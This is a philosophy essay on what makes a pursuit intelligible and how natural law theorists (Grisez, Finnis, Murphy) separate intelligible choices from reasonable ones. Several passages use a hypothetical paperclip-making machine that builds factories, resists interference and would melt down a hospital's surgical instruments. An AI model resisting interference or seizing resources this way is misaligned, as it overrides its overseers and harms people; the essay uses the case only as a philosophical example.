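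Many answers would meet Anscombe's requirement, since the mud need not be morally good or good on balance. The man can also be wrong about the mud. Her other example is a twig of mountain ash, or rowan, which people in parts of Britain once kept by the door to ward off witches. A man who wants a twig for that reason is mistaken about twigs, but safety from harm is worth having, so we can understand why he wants one. But Anscombe writes, in a line Bond quotes in *On Desiring the Desirable* (1981), that the good he has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good". If the man who wants the mud replies that it is desirable because it is brown, he hasn't told us what good he sees in it.

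She also makes an exception for whims. People drum their fingers on a table or stretch to see whether they can touch a spot on the wall, and if someone asks why, "no particular reason" is a good answer. The man could claim that he wants the mud on a whim. That would be easy to believe if he scooped some up as he passed a puddle, but less so if he hired a car, drove to an estuary and turned back halfway for a better saucer. According to Millgram, Anscombe argues that "no reason" can be the final answer for some of what a person does, but not for most of it.

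### Does the questioning really stop?

The test depends on some answers making it absurd to ask "what for?" again. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, accepts that some answers seem to do this but finds it hard to say why. In one of his examples, a man who eats purely for pleasure becomes convinced that only healthy food is enjoyable, so he orders a nut cutlet. Asked why, he says that it is healthy. If we stop asking there, we will mistake him for a hypochondriac. Gosling concludes that such an answer may make a desire intelligible without fully explaining it.

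His breakfast example causes more trouble. A man on holiday walks around a strange town looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. He is reasoning about how to get it and going to some effort, so this isn't a whim. But if someone asks what he wants breakfast for, he can't say. He may agree that it's enjoyable and keeps him going until lunch, but he had never thought about that before, so neither was his reason for setting out. Gosling wonders whether health and pleasure end the questioning only because everyone is used to people pursuing them. If so, breakfast could end it as well. And in a village where everybody had always kept a saucer of mud on the windowsill, asking what the mud was for might sound as silly as asking what breakfast is for.

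Anscombe's defenders could reply that the man, though he had not thought about the point of breakfast, can recognise it when he hears it, whereas the villagers may have nothing comparable to recognise. This reply is plausible, but it changes the test from what the agent had in mind to what he could find worthwhile if he thought about it. Gosling separates these two questions with the case of a beginner at chess. A teacher may ask why he moved his knight, either to learn what he was thinking or to make him consider whether threatening the queen served any strategy. The beginner might easily explain what he was thinking but have no idea whether the threat served a strategy.

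The looser test seems better for judging whether a pursuit is intelligible. We don't find people baffling just because they have never examined their habits. But Gosling's doubt about familiarity remains, because an observer may feel he sees the point of a pursuit when he has only got used to it.

### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn, an American moral philosopher, devised a case that specifies the agent's inner state. A man is in a peculiar state that leads him to turn on any radio he sees that is off, but he does not do this to hear anything. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that his behaviour isn't a reflex. He will enter a room because he thinks there are radios inside, but not if he thinks they will explode.

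Quinn could not see how this state gave the man even a weak reason to turn on a radio, even one within easy reach. The state may help explain what causes him to do it, but "it does not make the act sensible". Many philosophers have thought that a desire is simply a state that combines with beliefs to move a person to act. If they are right, the man desires to turn on radios, and if desires also give people reasons, he has a reason to do so. Anyone who shares Quinn's reaction must therefore deny that such a desire gives a reason, or hold that there is more to desire than a disposition to act.

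A Humean can reply that the man does have a reason, but one so weak that we overlook it. Mark Schroeder has argued that people often make this mistake. Smithies and Weiss therefore don't want to rely only on intuition. They argue that someone has a reason, in the sense relevant to what it is rational for him to do, only if reflection alone could entitle him to believe that he has it. When the radio man reflects, he finds no wish to listen and no enjoyment in turning the knob. He can discover his disposition only by watching what he does, as a stranger would, and the fact that he keeps doing something is not a reason to do it. A Humean who thinks that reasons are facts about what would satisfy a person, whether or not he could know them, will reject this constraint. But she must still say what would satisfy the radio man, who feels no better when the radio comes on.

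People who agree with Quinn about the case disagree about what the man lacks. Quinn thought the man doesn't see anything good in radios being on. Smithies and Weiss think he lacks a feeling. On their account, desires give people reasons only because they dispose people to feel attracted or averse to things, and since the radio man feels neither, he doesn't really desire to turn on radios. We can separate these diagnoses by changing the case. Suppose silent radios make him tense, and the tension lifts when he hears the click. His aim is now intelligible, because anyone can see the point of relief. Suppose instead that he feels drawn to radios being on but can't say what is good about it and gets no relief or pleasure from turning them on. Smithies and Weiss would say that the attraction gives him some reason. Anscombe would presumably still want to know what attracts him, but it isn't obvious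 that he must have an answer, since people sometimes feel drawn to a place or a face without being able to say why.

### The thesis that people pursue things as good

Anscombe and Quinn were both defending versions of an old thesis, now called *the guise of the good*, that whatever people pursue, they pursue as good in some respect. Oderberg (2015), in *All for the Good*, remarks that philosophers disagree about whether the thesis concerns action, intention, reasons or desire. They also disagree about whether it would be true because of the concept of agency or because of something deep in human nature.

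The thesis is compatible with people acting against their own judgement of what is best. In an example from Fix's *Intellectual Isolation*, someone judges that he should work on his paper but heads for the dance floor. His action is still intelligible, because dancing has obvious attractions. People can also see something as good without pursuing it. Gosling notes that a diner may consider lobster both tasty and indigestible and eat it because it is tasty. If he had left it alone, he could still have believed that it was tasty.

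One argument for the thesis starts from how people reason about what to do. Anscombe borrows an example from Aristotle in which a man reasons that dry food is good for men and that here is some dry food, so he'll have some. His starting point describes something he wants, but his premises are about the food and what is good about it, and don't include "I want dry food." If this example is typical, anyone who acts on reasoning must begin with something that looks worth having. The argument doesn't cover people who act without reasoning, but Anscombe's exception for whims covers many of those cases.

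Oderberg takes a different approach because he expects arguments over counterexamples to end in stalemate. He defines a living thing's good as the fulfilment of its natural tendencies, such as growth in a plant, or the pursuit of food, knowledge and friendship in a human being. He thinks the guise of the good follows almost automatically from this account. But he admits that the account is a lot to accept, and someone who doubts the guise of the good will probably doubt the account even more.

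### Grisez's reading of Aquinas

An earlier form of the thesis is what Aquinas called the first principle of practical reason: good is to be done and pursued, and evil is to be avoided. Grisez (1965), in *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, argues that Aquinas was stating a condition that all purposive human action meets, including the action of wicked people. He rejects the common interpretation of the principle as a moral command that God wrote in the human conscience. On that interpretation, people learn which acts are evil by checking whether they fit human nature, and then deduce what the command forbids.

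Grisez relies on Aquinas's comparison of the first practical principle with the principle of non-contradiction, which rules out affirming and denying the same thing at once. People seldom use the principle of non-contradiction as a premise, but they must respect it to say anything definite, true or false. For example, "Whales are fish" is false but not contradictory. Similarly, Grisez holds that a bad decision can satisfy the first practical principle, which requires only that action be directed "toward an intelligible purpose". A robber satisfies it because he wants something that money can buy. Somebody who ignored it altogether would behave chaotically, but would not be especially wicked.

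This reading depends on what "good" means in the principle. If it meant only moral goodness, wrongdoers would not be using practical reason at all, and it would be hard to see how they could be responsible for what they do. If it meant whatever anyone happens to want, there would be as many first principles as there are basic commitments. Grisez looks for a meaning between these extremes by tying "good" to the things human beings are naturally inclined towards, such as staying alive, raising children, knowing the truth and living with others. These are goods even when people pursue them badly, so a life is still a good when someone does wrong to save it.

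Grisez also denies that the principle is a command, because it directs action without adding the force of anyone's will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on natural law cites him when it describes the principle as one of "intelligibility of action". Other followers of Aquinas, including Ralph McInerny, have disputed Grisez's interpretation and held that the principle has moral content from the start. Murphy is closer to Grisez, since he separates intelligible action from reasonable choice. If McInerny is right about Aquinas, that separation may have less support in the tradition than its modern defenders suppose, though it could still be a good one.

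### People who seem to want the bad

Several philosophers think the guise of the good makes human beings look nicer than they are. In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker points out that people who are furious, envious or humiliated often want to hurt someone, and want this for its own sake. He also describes people who see all the good they could do but, through despair or exhaustion, have no desire to do it.

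The exhausted people are not counterexamples to the thesis as stated here, which doesn't require anyone to pursue the goods they see. The vengeful ones are a harder problem for it. A defender will say that revenge offers satisfaction, or restores the avenger's standing. Stocker's supporters can answer that hurting an enemy satisfies the avenger because he already wanted to hurt him, and that he didn't want to do it for the satisfaction. This seems right about some people, and the defender then has to find something that the avenger sees as good in the harm itself, perhaps that his enemy deserves it. Some avengers do think this, but it isn't clear that all of them do.

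Milton's Satan, who says "Evil be thou my good", is the most famous test case. Anscombe thought that his words made sense. She thought we could ask him what was good about evil's being evil, and he might reply by condemning goodness as slavish and praising the freedom of a will that submits to nobody. In *The Guise of the Good* (1992), David Velleman complains that this makes Satan rather "sappy", since he still loves the good. Velleman sees no reason why Satan couldn't want evil because it is evil. He also argues more generally that to want something is to treat it as something to be brought about, which doesn't require any view of its value. For example, a small child can want a biscuit long before she has the idea that some things are worth wanting.

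Sergio Tenenbaum, who defends the thesis in *Appearances of the Good* (2007), compares desires to visual appearances. Two lines can look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal, and something can likewise appear good to a person who judges it to be bad. The child need not be a problem for the thesis either, since she can believe there is a biscuit on the table without having the concept of truth. If desire aims at the good in the way belief aims at truth, she can also want the biscuit without thinking about goodness.

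This is a good answer to Velleman, but it could make the thesis too easy to satisfy. If wanting something *is* its appearing good, we can say that the saucer of mud appears good to the man who wants it without learning what he sees in it. To use the thesis as a test, as Anscombe does, we have to be able to say what the apparent good is.

Kieran Setiya attacks the link between reasons and goodness in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007). He argues that to act for a reason, an agent needs a belief about what explains her action, but doesn't need to believe that the explanation also justifies it. Suppose a man snubs his neighbour because their grandfathers quarrelled over a fence. He knows that this is why he does it, but he thinks that an old quarrel doesn't justify snubbing anybody. On Setiya's account, the man can be acting for a reason that he considers no good at all.

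Joseph Raz also defends the thesis, but in a weaker form than critics sometimes suppose. In his view, a person need not think that her action is the best one available, because several options usually have adequate support. In a passage that Bridges (2023) quotes in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, Raz says that we act for "the reason which, as we see it, supports the option we pursue". He also takes the thesis to describe how people normally act for reasons, and allows that some intentional actions fall outside it. The man with the inherited quarrel might fit Raz's account after all, if he feels that he owes something to his grandfather. If he does not, Raz can treat him as an exception that we understand by comparison with normal cases.

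The critics have probably shown that some people act without seeing anything good in what they do. This refutes the universal thesis, but it doesn't remove the difference between intelligible and unintelligible pursuits. We can know why Setiya's man snubs his neighbour and still not know what he sees in it, because by his own account he sees nothing in it. If so, a pursuit can be intentional, and even undertaken for a reason in Setiya's sense, while failing Anscombe's test.

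### Murphy's nine goods

To apply the test, we need to know which answers count. Murphy lists nine basic goods: life, knowledge, friendship and community, religion, aesthetic experience, happiness, inner peace, excellence in agency, and excellence in play and work. On his theory, each can give an action a point by itself. The scholar's manuscripts serve knowledge, and the traveller who visits the sea is presumably looking for something beautiful or restful. Murphy needs separate principles to decide whether choosing these things is reasonable.

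Murphy thinks that people can arrive at the list either by reflecting on their own inclinations and noticing what they take to be worth pursuing, or by studying what it is for human beings to flourish. He argues that both methods pick out the same goods. Chappell, a philosopher in the same tradition who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts this. To Chappell, religion and friendship don't look like things a zoologist would discover by studying human beings. The list doesn't look like a record of what people take as basic either, since few of them do things for the sake of "excellence in agency".

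The omissions from Murphy's list matter more. It leaves out pleasure and the avoidance of pain, as do the lists of other natural law theorists, such as Grisez and Finnis. But Chappell describes someone who steps into a coffee shop for a moment because they love the smell of coffee, then leaves without buying anything. This seems as easy to understand as taking an aspirin for a headache.

In reply, Murphy follows Aristotle in treating pleasure as an aspect of an enjoyable activity. A golfer plays for the sake of golf, which is a kind of play, so pleasure need not be counted as a separate good. Chappell accepts this about golf but not about coffee. The man in the coffee shop isn't exercising a skill or learning anything, and he is there for the pleasure of the smell. Murphy could try to count this as aesthetic experience, but that would not work for the pleasure of scratching an itch.

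Murphy argues that people have a reason to avoid pain because they desire to avoid it. He finds the idea of having a reason to avoid a pain one doesn't mind as puzzling as that of having a reason to avoid a sensation of blue. Chappell replies that pain, unlike a sensation of blue, is bad in itself, and that this is reason enough to avoid it. Most people will probably side with Chappell. Murphy's answer also has an awkward consequence for a theory of which pursuits have a point. If a desire to be rid of a sensation can create a reason, a strong desire for mud might create one too, since inner peace is on the list and a man tormented by his longing for mud would get some peace from having it.

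The obvious fix is to add pleasure and freedom from pain to the list. Then the dust collector's pursuit becomes intelligible once he says he enjoys it. This seems right if the enjoyment is real, since plenty of harmless hobbies look odd from outside. But saying "I enjoy it" isn't always enough. Anscombe allows us to ask what the pleasure of it is, and the collector might tell us about the fine differences between dust from a library and dust from a barn. Millgram mentions someone who says he goes to funerals because they are fun. That answer also ends a conversation, but not because his listeners now understand him.

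Chappell also objects that an action can be intelligible without aiming at human flourishing. The flourishing of the Amazon's ecology seems worth protecting apart from anything it does for people. If so, a woman who guards a remote forest that nobody will ever visit is doing something intelligible, though her aim isn't an aspect of human flourishing. Murphy could say she is expressing some excellence of her own. But she would probably say she is doing it for the forest, and we would understand her.

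These objections make it doubtful that any short list of human goods could settle which pursuits are intelligible. Millgram thinks that followers of Anscombe shouldn't look for a list, because that would be like trying to list all the possible premises of valid arguments. That may be too pessimistic, since Murphy's list identifies things that nearly everyone recognises as worth pursuing. The list works better as a collection of clear cases than as a test of which pursuits are intelligible.

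### Intelligible to whom?

A visitor who has never heard of witches is baffled by a rowan twig over a door. Once a neighbour who grew up with the stories explains them, he can see the point of the twig without believing them. So "unintelligible" sometimes means only that the observer needs more information. The radio man's case is different because Quinn has already told us everything relevant, and more information about radios wouldn't help.

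What counts as an explanation also depends on what the questioner wants to know. In Bridges's example, a woman drives downtown to get a haircut. A friend asks why she didn't take the train, and she complains about the timetable. When the friend asks about the timetable, she blames the mayor. All of this helps to explain why she drove. But Bridges thinks that "to get a haircut" has a special role, because giving the reason for which someone acts means giving the point the action has for her. The city's budget helps to explain her drive, but it isn't part of what she hoped to achieve.

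An observer can therefore predict somebody very well without understanding him in this sense. Someone who had followed the radio man for a week could forecast which rooms he would enter and what he would do there. A neurologist who found the cause of his condition could explain the behaviour as well as predict it. Neither would know what he sees in it, because he doesn't see anything in it. Conversely, we may see exactly why a friend loves two cities but have no idea which one she will visit this summer.

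The paperclip maker is easy to understand in the sense that we can predict what it will do: gather metal, build factories and resist interference with them. We can also explain what the metal is for, since it is a means to making paperclips. But if we ask what the paperclips are for, we can give only the human answer, that they hold papers together. That can't be why the machine pursues them, since it would turn the papers into paperclips if it could.

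The machine might find nothing attractive or good in paperclips. Smithies and Weiss use the term "affective zombie" for a creature whose states move it to act exactly as feelings move us, but which never feels attracted or averse to anything. If the machine is like this, it is a much more capable version of the radio man. On their account, it would have no desire for paperclips and no reason to make them, however cleverly it did so. Those who follow Anscombe or Quinn would ask whether it sees paperclips as good in any way, which is a different question from whether it has feelings. A high score for paperclips in its memory would not settle the matter, since the radio man could also keep a tally of radios and try to increase it.

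Aquinas defines good as what each thing tends towards. The machine tends towards paperclips, so this sense of "good" would make its aim intelligible at once. But Grisez warns against reading too much into such tendencies. Sugar tends to dissolve in hot coffee, but dissolving is not its purpose. The machine is far more flexible than sugar because it changes its plans when they fail, and that is a good reason to describe it as pursuing an end. But this flexibility doesn't show whether the machine finds anything about the end worthwhile.

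But suppose the machine delights in the gleam of a new paperclip or finds beauty in rows of identical curves. We could then understand why it makes its first thousand paperclips as easily as we understand why someone collects stamps. We would still object if it took a hospital's surgical instruments to make more.

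## How can a pursuit be intelligible and still unreasonable?

A robber who kills for money and a machine that melts down surgical instruments because it loves the gleam of paperclips can both have an answer to the question "what for?". Natural law theorists think such an answer makes a choice intelligible by identifying the good it pursues, but doesn't establish that the choice is reasonable. To be reasonable, the choice must also satisfy further principles about how the agent treats that good and the other goods the choice affects.

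### Having a point is not enough

In *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987) present the two stages as a weaker and a stronger demand. The weaker demand comes from the principle that good is to be done and pursued, which they interpret as a ban on pointlessness. People usually break it in undramatic ways. A woman keeps deliberating about what she should have said at an interview years ago, although no decision depends on it. A man keeps up a habit that no longer does him any good, and admits that it's silly. A person meets the weaker demand by acting for at least one basic good, and any benefit is enough.

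The stronger demand is that only the principles directing people to the basic goods should shape someone's thinking about what to do. Grisez and colleagues hold that being morally good means being completely reasonable in this sense.

In one of their examples, someone finds a new novel on the reserve shelf of a public library, throws away the six-month waiting list attached to it, and takes the book home. He wants to read the novel, and reading it will benefit him. If he had found it on the open shelves, nobody could have objected. But he knows that people can't live together in harmony if they treat one another like this. He justifies taking the book by telling himself that he hasn't used the library much lately, or that the librarians should have bought more copies. So he acts on one of the principles that bear on his choice and ignores another.

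Grisez and his colleagues blame feelings for this kind of lapse. They think that people guided by reason alone would give every good its due, and that people go wrong when eagerness or anger leads them to consider only some of the goods at stake. This is plausible for the man with the novel, but seems less so for someone who coldly works out that he can get away with taking the book. His choice seems just as unreasonable, so the fault probably lies in what he disregards, whatever the cause.

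### Why adding up the goods doesn't settle the matter

Many natural law theorists deny that any single scale can measure every good. If one could, the second stage would need only one rule, to choose the option with the highest total. These theorists call goods *incommensurable* when no common measure could show that one option contains all the value of another and more.

Grisez and colleagues distinguish two claims that they had sometimes conflated in earlier work. The first is that basic kinds of good, such as knowledge and friendship, have no common measure. If they had one, they would either be the same kind of good or owe their value to something more fundamental, in which case they would not be basic. The second is that whenever a person has a real choice to make, each option has some appeal that the other lacks. This can be true even when only one kind of good is involved, as when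 someone who wants a rest chooses between a holiday at the beach and one in the mountains.

An option can promise a real benefit and still be one that a person ought to exclude. Grisez (2001), in *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment*, rejects the idea that people may set whatever priorities they like for this reason. If goods can't be added up into a total, the principles that exclude such an option must concern how people treat goods. On Murphy's account in *Natural Law and Practical Rationality*, basic goods give people reasons to pursue, take part in and protect them, and reasons not to damage them. For example, a man who can't measure friendship against knowledge can still notice that he is treating his friends as if they were worth nothing.

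### Three routes from the good to the right

Murphy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on natural law describes three ways to find these principles. One is the *master rule* approach, in which a theorist identifies a single, very general rule about responding to goods and derives more specific rules from it and facts about the world. Finnis has argued that Aquinas's master rule was to love one's neighbour as oneself.

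The *method* approach replaces the master rule with a test. A choice is defective if it presupposes something false about the basic goods, and a theorist can justify a rule by showing that it excludes only such choices. This approach starts with fewer moral assumptions but requires a good deal of knowledge about the goods.

On the *virtue* approach, a person of practical wisdom can see which responses to the good are defective without needing a rule or a test. If such a person never lies, and sees lying as a defective response to the good, others can learn from her that lying is wrong. Murphy points out that defenders of the first two approaches can accept this too, since they usually admit that rules don't cover every situation. But the virtue approach isn't much help in a dispute, because people who disagree about whether a goal is reasonable will often disagree about who is wise.

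### Finnis's nine requirements

Finnis followed the method approach in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), although he later adopted Grisez's master rule. He counts practical reasonableness, which is using one's intelligence to choose what to do and how to live, as itself a basic good. His nine requirements describe what it involves.

The first requirement is to have a coherent plan of life, though not a timetable, because someone who follows each craving as it arises will miss goods that take years, such as a marriage or the mastery of an instrument. The second requirement prohibits arbitrary preferences among values. Nobody can pursue every good wholeheartedly, so a person may concentrate on a few because of her talents, her circumstances or even her tastes. But she shouldn't conclude that the others are worthless. Finnis's example is a scholar with little taste for friendship, who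 would be unreasonable to deny that friendship is good in itself.

The third requirement, the ban on arbitrary preferences among persons, relies on the idea that anyone can share in the basic goods. The mere fact that a benefit would be mine is therefore no reason to prefer it. Finnis still leaves a lot of room for self-preference, because people take part in these goods largely by running their own lives. He uses the Golden Rule to check whether a preference has gone too far.

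The fourth and fifth requirements are in tension. *Detachment* means not caring so much about one project that life would lose its point if the project failed. *Commitment* means not abandoning projects lightly. Finnis thinks fanatics lack detachment and drifters lack commitment.

The sixth requirement is to be reasonably efficient. Finnis lets consequences count here because people can compare outcomes when the same good in the same person is at stake. A police officer who has to stop an attacker should stun him rather than wound him, and wound him rather than kill him.

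The seventh requirement is to respect every basic good in every act by never choosing to damage one, even to achieve something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article uses Finnis's argument for this requirement to illustrate the method approach. If someone destroys an instance of a basic good for no further purpose, he treats it as valueless, which it isn't. If he destroys it to bring about another good, his choice makes sense only if the second good is worth more, but incommensurable goods are never worth more or less than one another. Either way, he presupposes something false. Finnis concludes that intending to destroy an instance of a basic good is always wrong, so he prohibits all murder and, because he regards lying as an attack on knowledge, all lying.

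The eighth requirement is to promote the common good of one's communities. The ninth is to follow one's conscience, even when it is mistaken, because anyone who acts against his own judgement is willing to do what he believes is unreasonable.

### Grisez's first principle and its eight modes

Grisez begins with what he calls the first principle of morality, which is to choose only what is "compatible with a will toward integral human fulfillment" (*Christian Moral Principles*, 1983). *Integral human fulfilment* would be the realisation of all the basic goods in all human beings, living together in harmony.

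Nobody can aim at this directly, because it would have to include everyone who has already died. Grisez calls it an ideal rather than a goal. People follow it by living in a way that would contribute to such a community if one were possible. No one can act for every good or live alongside everyone else, but in *Christian Moral Principles* Grisez argues that anyone can act for some goods without choosing against the rest, and can cooperate with some people without putting up barriers to others.

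Grisez then makes the principle more specific with eight "modes of responsibility". Each rules out one way feelings can lead people to respond badly to the goods. The table paraphrases the list in *Christian Moral Principles* and gives an invented violation of each mode.

| Mode | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| 1. Don't let inertia keep you from acting for a good | A man never visits a sick friend because he can't be bothered |
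| 2. Don't go it alone out of enthusiasm or impatience when others could share in the good | A volunteer takes over every job at the village fair |
| 3. Don't satisfy a desire unless this also serves some good beyond satisfying it | A collector buys one more stamp out of habit, long after he has lost interest |
| 4. Don't give in to an aversion unless this also avoids some evil beyond the strain of enduring it | A squeamish man won't bandage his brother's cut |
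| 5. Don't favour anyone because of your feelings unless the goods themselves require it | A teacher gives her free hour to the pupil whose name she likes |
| 6. Don't prefer the experience of a good to its fuller reality | A student wants to feel learned more than he wants to learn |
| 7. Don't damage a good out of hostility | A gardener poisons the dog of a neighbour who insulted him |
| 8. Don't damage one instance of a good because you want another more | A doctor infects a patient to find out how a disease develops |

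Grisez argues that each mode rules out something the others allow. A person could avoid being ruled by desires and aversions by doing nothing, so the first mode requires him to do something worthwhile. He could then pursue worthwhile things in a completely self-centred way, which the sixth mode excludes. He could even be fair to everyone and still take revenge on those who harm him, which the seventh forbids.

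Some of the modes are controversial. The third seems to forbid scratching an itch for the relief alone, which people who count pleasure as a good will find hard to accept.

### Murphy's test for plans

Murphy develops his own version of the method approach in chapter five of his book. He evaluates the plan of action a person adopts, because a plan shows what the person takes to be worth having, and for whom. A plan is unreasonable if it doesn't fit what the goods are really like.

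This gives Murphy a way to argue against rival theories. An egoist's rule would be right if a person's only reasons came from her own good. A consequentialist's rule of bringing about the most good would be right if goods could be added together. Murphy rejects both conditions and describes his theory as anti-consequentialist.

Murphy defends his own principles in the same way. He opposes plans that dismiss or devalue a basic good, because each basic good is a reason for action by itself, and plans that dismiss or devalue persons, because the good of other people matters too. He also rejects destroying one good as a means to another, for much the same reason as Finnis. He rejects inefficient plans because someone who wastes a chance to realise a good, and gains nothing by it, isn't treating it as good. His principles for agents also allow him to criticise the way somebody plans in general,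 even if each of her plans is acceptable.

On this account, devaluing something is different from declining to pursue it. A woman who never learns an instrument because she prefers to study birds doesn't devalue music. She would devalue it if she tore down a concert hall to improve her view of a nest and thought nothing of value had been lost.

### The scholar and his child

The scholar who spends the grocery money on manuscripts satisfies many of these principles. He has a coherent plan of life, is committed to it, and pursues it efficiently, since he buys good manuscripts cheaply. If he sincerely believes that scholarship comes first, he is also following his conscience. He isn't lazy or hostile to his child. Because he is pursuing a genuine good, he doesn't breach Grisez's third or sixth mode unless he only wants the thrill of owning old books.

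More surprisingly, the scholar doesn't clearly breach the strictest principles, Finnis's seventh requirement and Grisez's eighth mode. Natural law theorists distinguish what a person chooses as an end or a means from the side effects he foresees. The scholar's means is spending the money. The child's hunger is a side effect, because it doesn't help him get the manuscripts and he would be happy if a neighbour fed the child. The hunger would be a means if he kept the child hungry so that charitable visitors would give him money for books.

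The clearest charge against him is partiality. He puts his own knowledge ahead of his child's health, for no reason he would accept if he were the hungry one. This breaches the ban on arbitrary preferences among persons and Grisez's fifth mode. He also fails the common good of his family and a commitment he took on as a father. If he can't bear to let a manuscript go, he lacks detachment too. He may just be devoted to scholarship, but if he regards his child's health as unimportant, he also breaches the ban on arbitrary preferences among values.

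The scholar could deny that his preference is arbitrary. The manuscripts will go to another buyer tomorrow, he says, while the child will only be hungry for a week. He might sincerely add that he would have gone hungry at that age for the sake of such a library. The Golden Rule doesn't condemn someone this consistent. A natural law theorist has to answer that the scholar's willingness to go hungry shows how little he values health, and that he is wrong about its value. So the principle about persons can condemn him only when combined with a view about which goods matter to a child.

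Suppose the scholar pays for his manuscripts by cutting back on the child's sweets rather than the child's dinners. He may be a little mean, but the child is well. If he also buys fewer manuscripts and reads them after the child is asleep, it becomes hard to find a defect. If the child is grown up and lives elsewhere, the scholar could reasonably even live on bread and lentils for the sake of the library, as long as he doesn't ruin his own health. Now suppose the child does go hungry for one evening, but the manuscript contains the only surviving description of a treatment the child urgently needs. The scholar is then buying it for the child's sake, and few people would object.

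Knowledge and health are equally good in all these versions, and the scholar can find the manuscripts equally fascinating. Only the way he treats the child to get them varies. The two-stage account predicts this. But a consequentialist can explain the same judgements by saying that the harm to the child shrinks or the benefit grows until the total favours the purchase. To separate the two explanations, we could imagine that the scholar's edition will give a little pleasure to a million readers, but only if the child starves. Most people would still call the purchase unreasonable. The consequentialist may reply that a life outweighs a million small pleasures. But he then needs to measure the pleasures against the life without simply repeating the judgement he set out to explain.

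### An agent who recognises only one good

An archivist might see no point in anything except knowledge. He eats so that he can keep reading, and keeps up with friends because they lend him books. He harms nobody, but he is unreasonable by the standards of Finnis and Murphy because he treats life and friendship as mere means when they are goods in themselves.

Grisez also objects that no one can organise a whole life around a good such as knowledge, because many choices have nothing to do with it, and because an upright person will give up any amount of it if getting it would require wrongdoing. He thinks that only harmony with God could be at stake in every choice. But someone who rejects that conclusion can deny that a life needs a single purpose.

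These criticisms may not move the archivist, because he recognises only one good and so can't rank or combine goods badly by his own standards. Before we can criticise him for neglecting friendship, we have to persuade him that friendship is a good, which belongs to the first stage. But the principle about persons applies even if knowledge is the only good. If the archivist burned a rival's library after reading every book in it, he would be favouring his own knowledge over hers. Whether a paperclip maker resembles the archivist depends on whether the goods it ignores give it any reasons.

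### Are the principles derived or assumed?

Critics of this account can accept the list of goods and still ask where the principles come from. Murphy raises this question about Grisez in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Grisez argues that a first principle of morality must guide choices towards overall human fulfilment without excluding ways of life that might contribute to a complete human community. Murphy replies that this "presupposes an awful lot", because someone could know that health and knowledge are good without knowing that a proper response to them must be directed towards a complete community.

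Grisez and colleagues answer that the first principle of morality only expresses what the practical principles require when taken together. They argue that each basic good is a reason for action no matter whose good it is, so the child's health is as much a reason for the scholar as his own. On their view, someone who chooses immorally responds to some of these reasons as if there were no others.

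This reply is persuasive up to a point. A juror who considers only the evidence of guilt doesn't contradict the rest of the evidence, but she reasons badly, and it would be odd to ask for a special principle explaining why she should consider all of it. Similarly, someone who ignores some of the relevant reasons responds to them defectively. But this supports only a very general demand to take every relevant reason into account. The scholar could consider his child's hunger carefully and still buy the manuscripts, and we would then need a more specific principle to criticise him. We would also need the claim about proper names, which Humeans will reject because they tie the scholar's reasons to what he cares about.

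Grisez seems not to have derived the modes of responsibility from his first principle originally. *Christian Moral Principles* presents them as derived from it, but in *The Derivation of the Modes of Responsibility and Moral Absolutes* Grisez says that he and his colleagues found them by searching the history of moral philosophy for mistaken proposals of a first principle. He thinks they can derive the seventh and eighth modes, but he admits that some moral absolutes he accepts, such as the prohibition of fornication, don't reduce to those two. His formulation of the first principle also changed. He and his colleagues call an early version defective because it expressed only two of the modes and left out the basis they share with others, such as fairness. None of this shows that the modes are wrong, since mathematicians often believe a theorem before they can prove it. But it suggests that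 Grisez was more confident of the modes than of the principle that was supposed to support them.

The method approach should do better because it relies only on facts about the goods, but Finnis's argument against destroying a good has a gap. He says that destroying one good to obtain another makes sense only if the second is worth more. Yet a woman who chooses the beach over the mountains doesn't presuppose that the beach is worth more. If people can reasonably choose between incommensurable goods without ranking them, someone who destroys one good to obtain another may not be ranking them either.

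Finnis can reply that the woman merely leaves the mountains for another time, whereas the destroyer acts against something he has reason to protect, which only a weightier reason could justify. Many people will agree, but they are then accepting that damaging a good requires more justification than passing it up. This looks like a principle about how to treat goods rather than a fact about what they are. Murphy's argument against destroying goods as a means seems to need the same principle.

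Some critics object that even a successful derivation would fall short of morality. The 2011 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article considers the view that obligation is essentially social, so that people are obligated only if somebody is in a position to demand something of them. On this view, the scholar responds defectively to the goods but does wrong only if someone, such as his child or God, has standing to hold him to account. The 2025 revision suggests that fellow human beings might have that standing, but leaves open how natural law theorists could explain this. The objection concerns wrongness, so a critic who makes it can still call the scholar unreasonable.

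### Does incommensurability hold?

Grisez and colleagues argue that when a person has a choice, each option has some appeal that the other lacks. That seems true, but one option may still be better. Suppose a woman is reading by a lake when a swimmer calls for help. The last chapter of her novel offers something the rescue doesn't, yet hardly anyone would say the two can't be compared.

The natural law theorist can explain why a reader should put down her book to help a drowning swimmer without comparing the value of the book with that of the swimmer's life. The reader would be treating the swimmer unfairly, because she would want help if she were drowning. This explanation is reasonable, but it faces a problem when no one else is involved. Suppose a man whose house is on fire wants to stay and finish a crossword. He isn't being unfair to anybody, and he doesn't intend to damage his life.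 The theorist could say that he lacks a coherent plan, since he is giving up every later crossword for this one. But if he didn't care about later crosswords, most of us would still want to say that his life is worth more than the puzzle.

A more modest view is that people can rank some options and not others. Isaiah Berlin, for example, thought that people have many goals and that not all of them can be compared. This view is easier to believe, but it still requires a second stage. Someone choosing between medicine and music may be unable to rank them, and would then need principles about how to treat the goods involved. But the modest view supports fewer absolute prohibitions. Finnis's argument against destroying a good depends on the claim that no instance of a basic good is worth more than another. If some are worth more, his argument doesn't rule out destroying a lesser good for the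 sake of a greater one, and an absolute prohibition would need a different argument.

### Can the goods be described without morality?

The two-stage structure also assumes that theorists can identify the goods before they decide what is moral. In *The Principles of Natural Law*, McInerny, like other critics, disputes this and examines Grisez and Finnis's claim that the first principles are "pre-moral".

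The lists of goods give such critics some support, since Finnis includes practical reasonableness and Murphy includes excellence in agency. If being reasonable is one of the goods, the first stage seems to contain the second. Friendship raises a similar doubt, because people disagree about whether two thieves who are loyal only to each other are friends. If they aren't, we can't say what friendship is without saying something about how people should behave.

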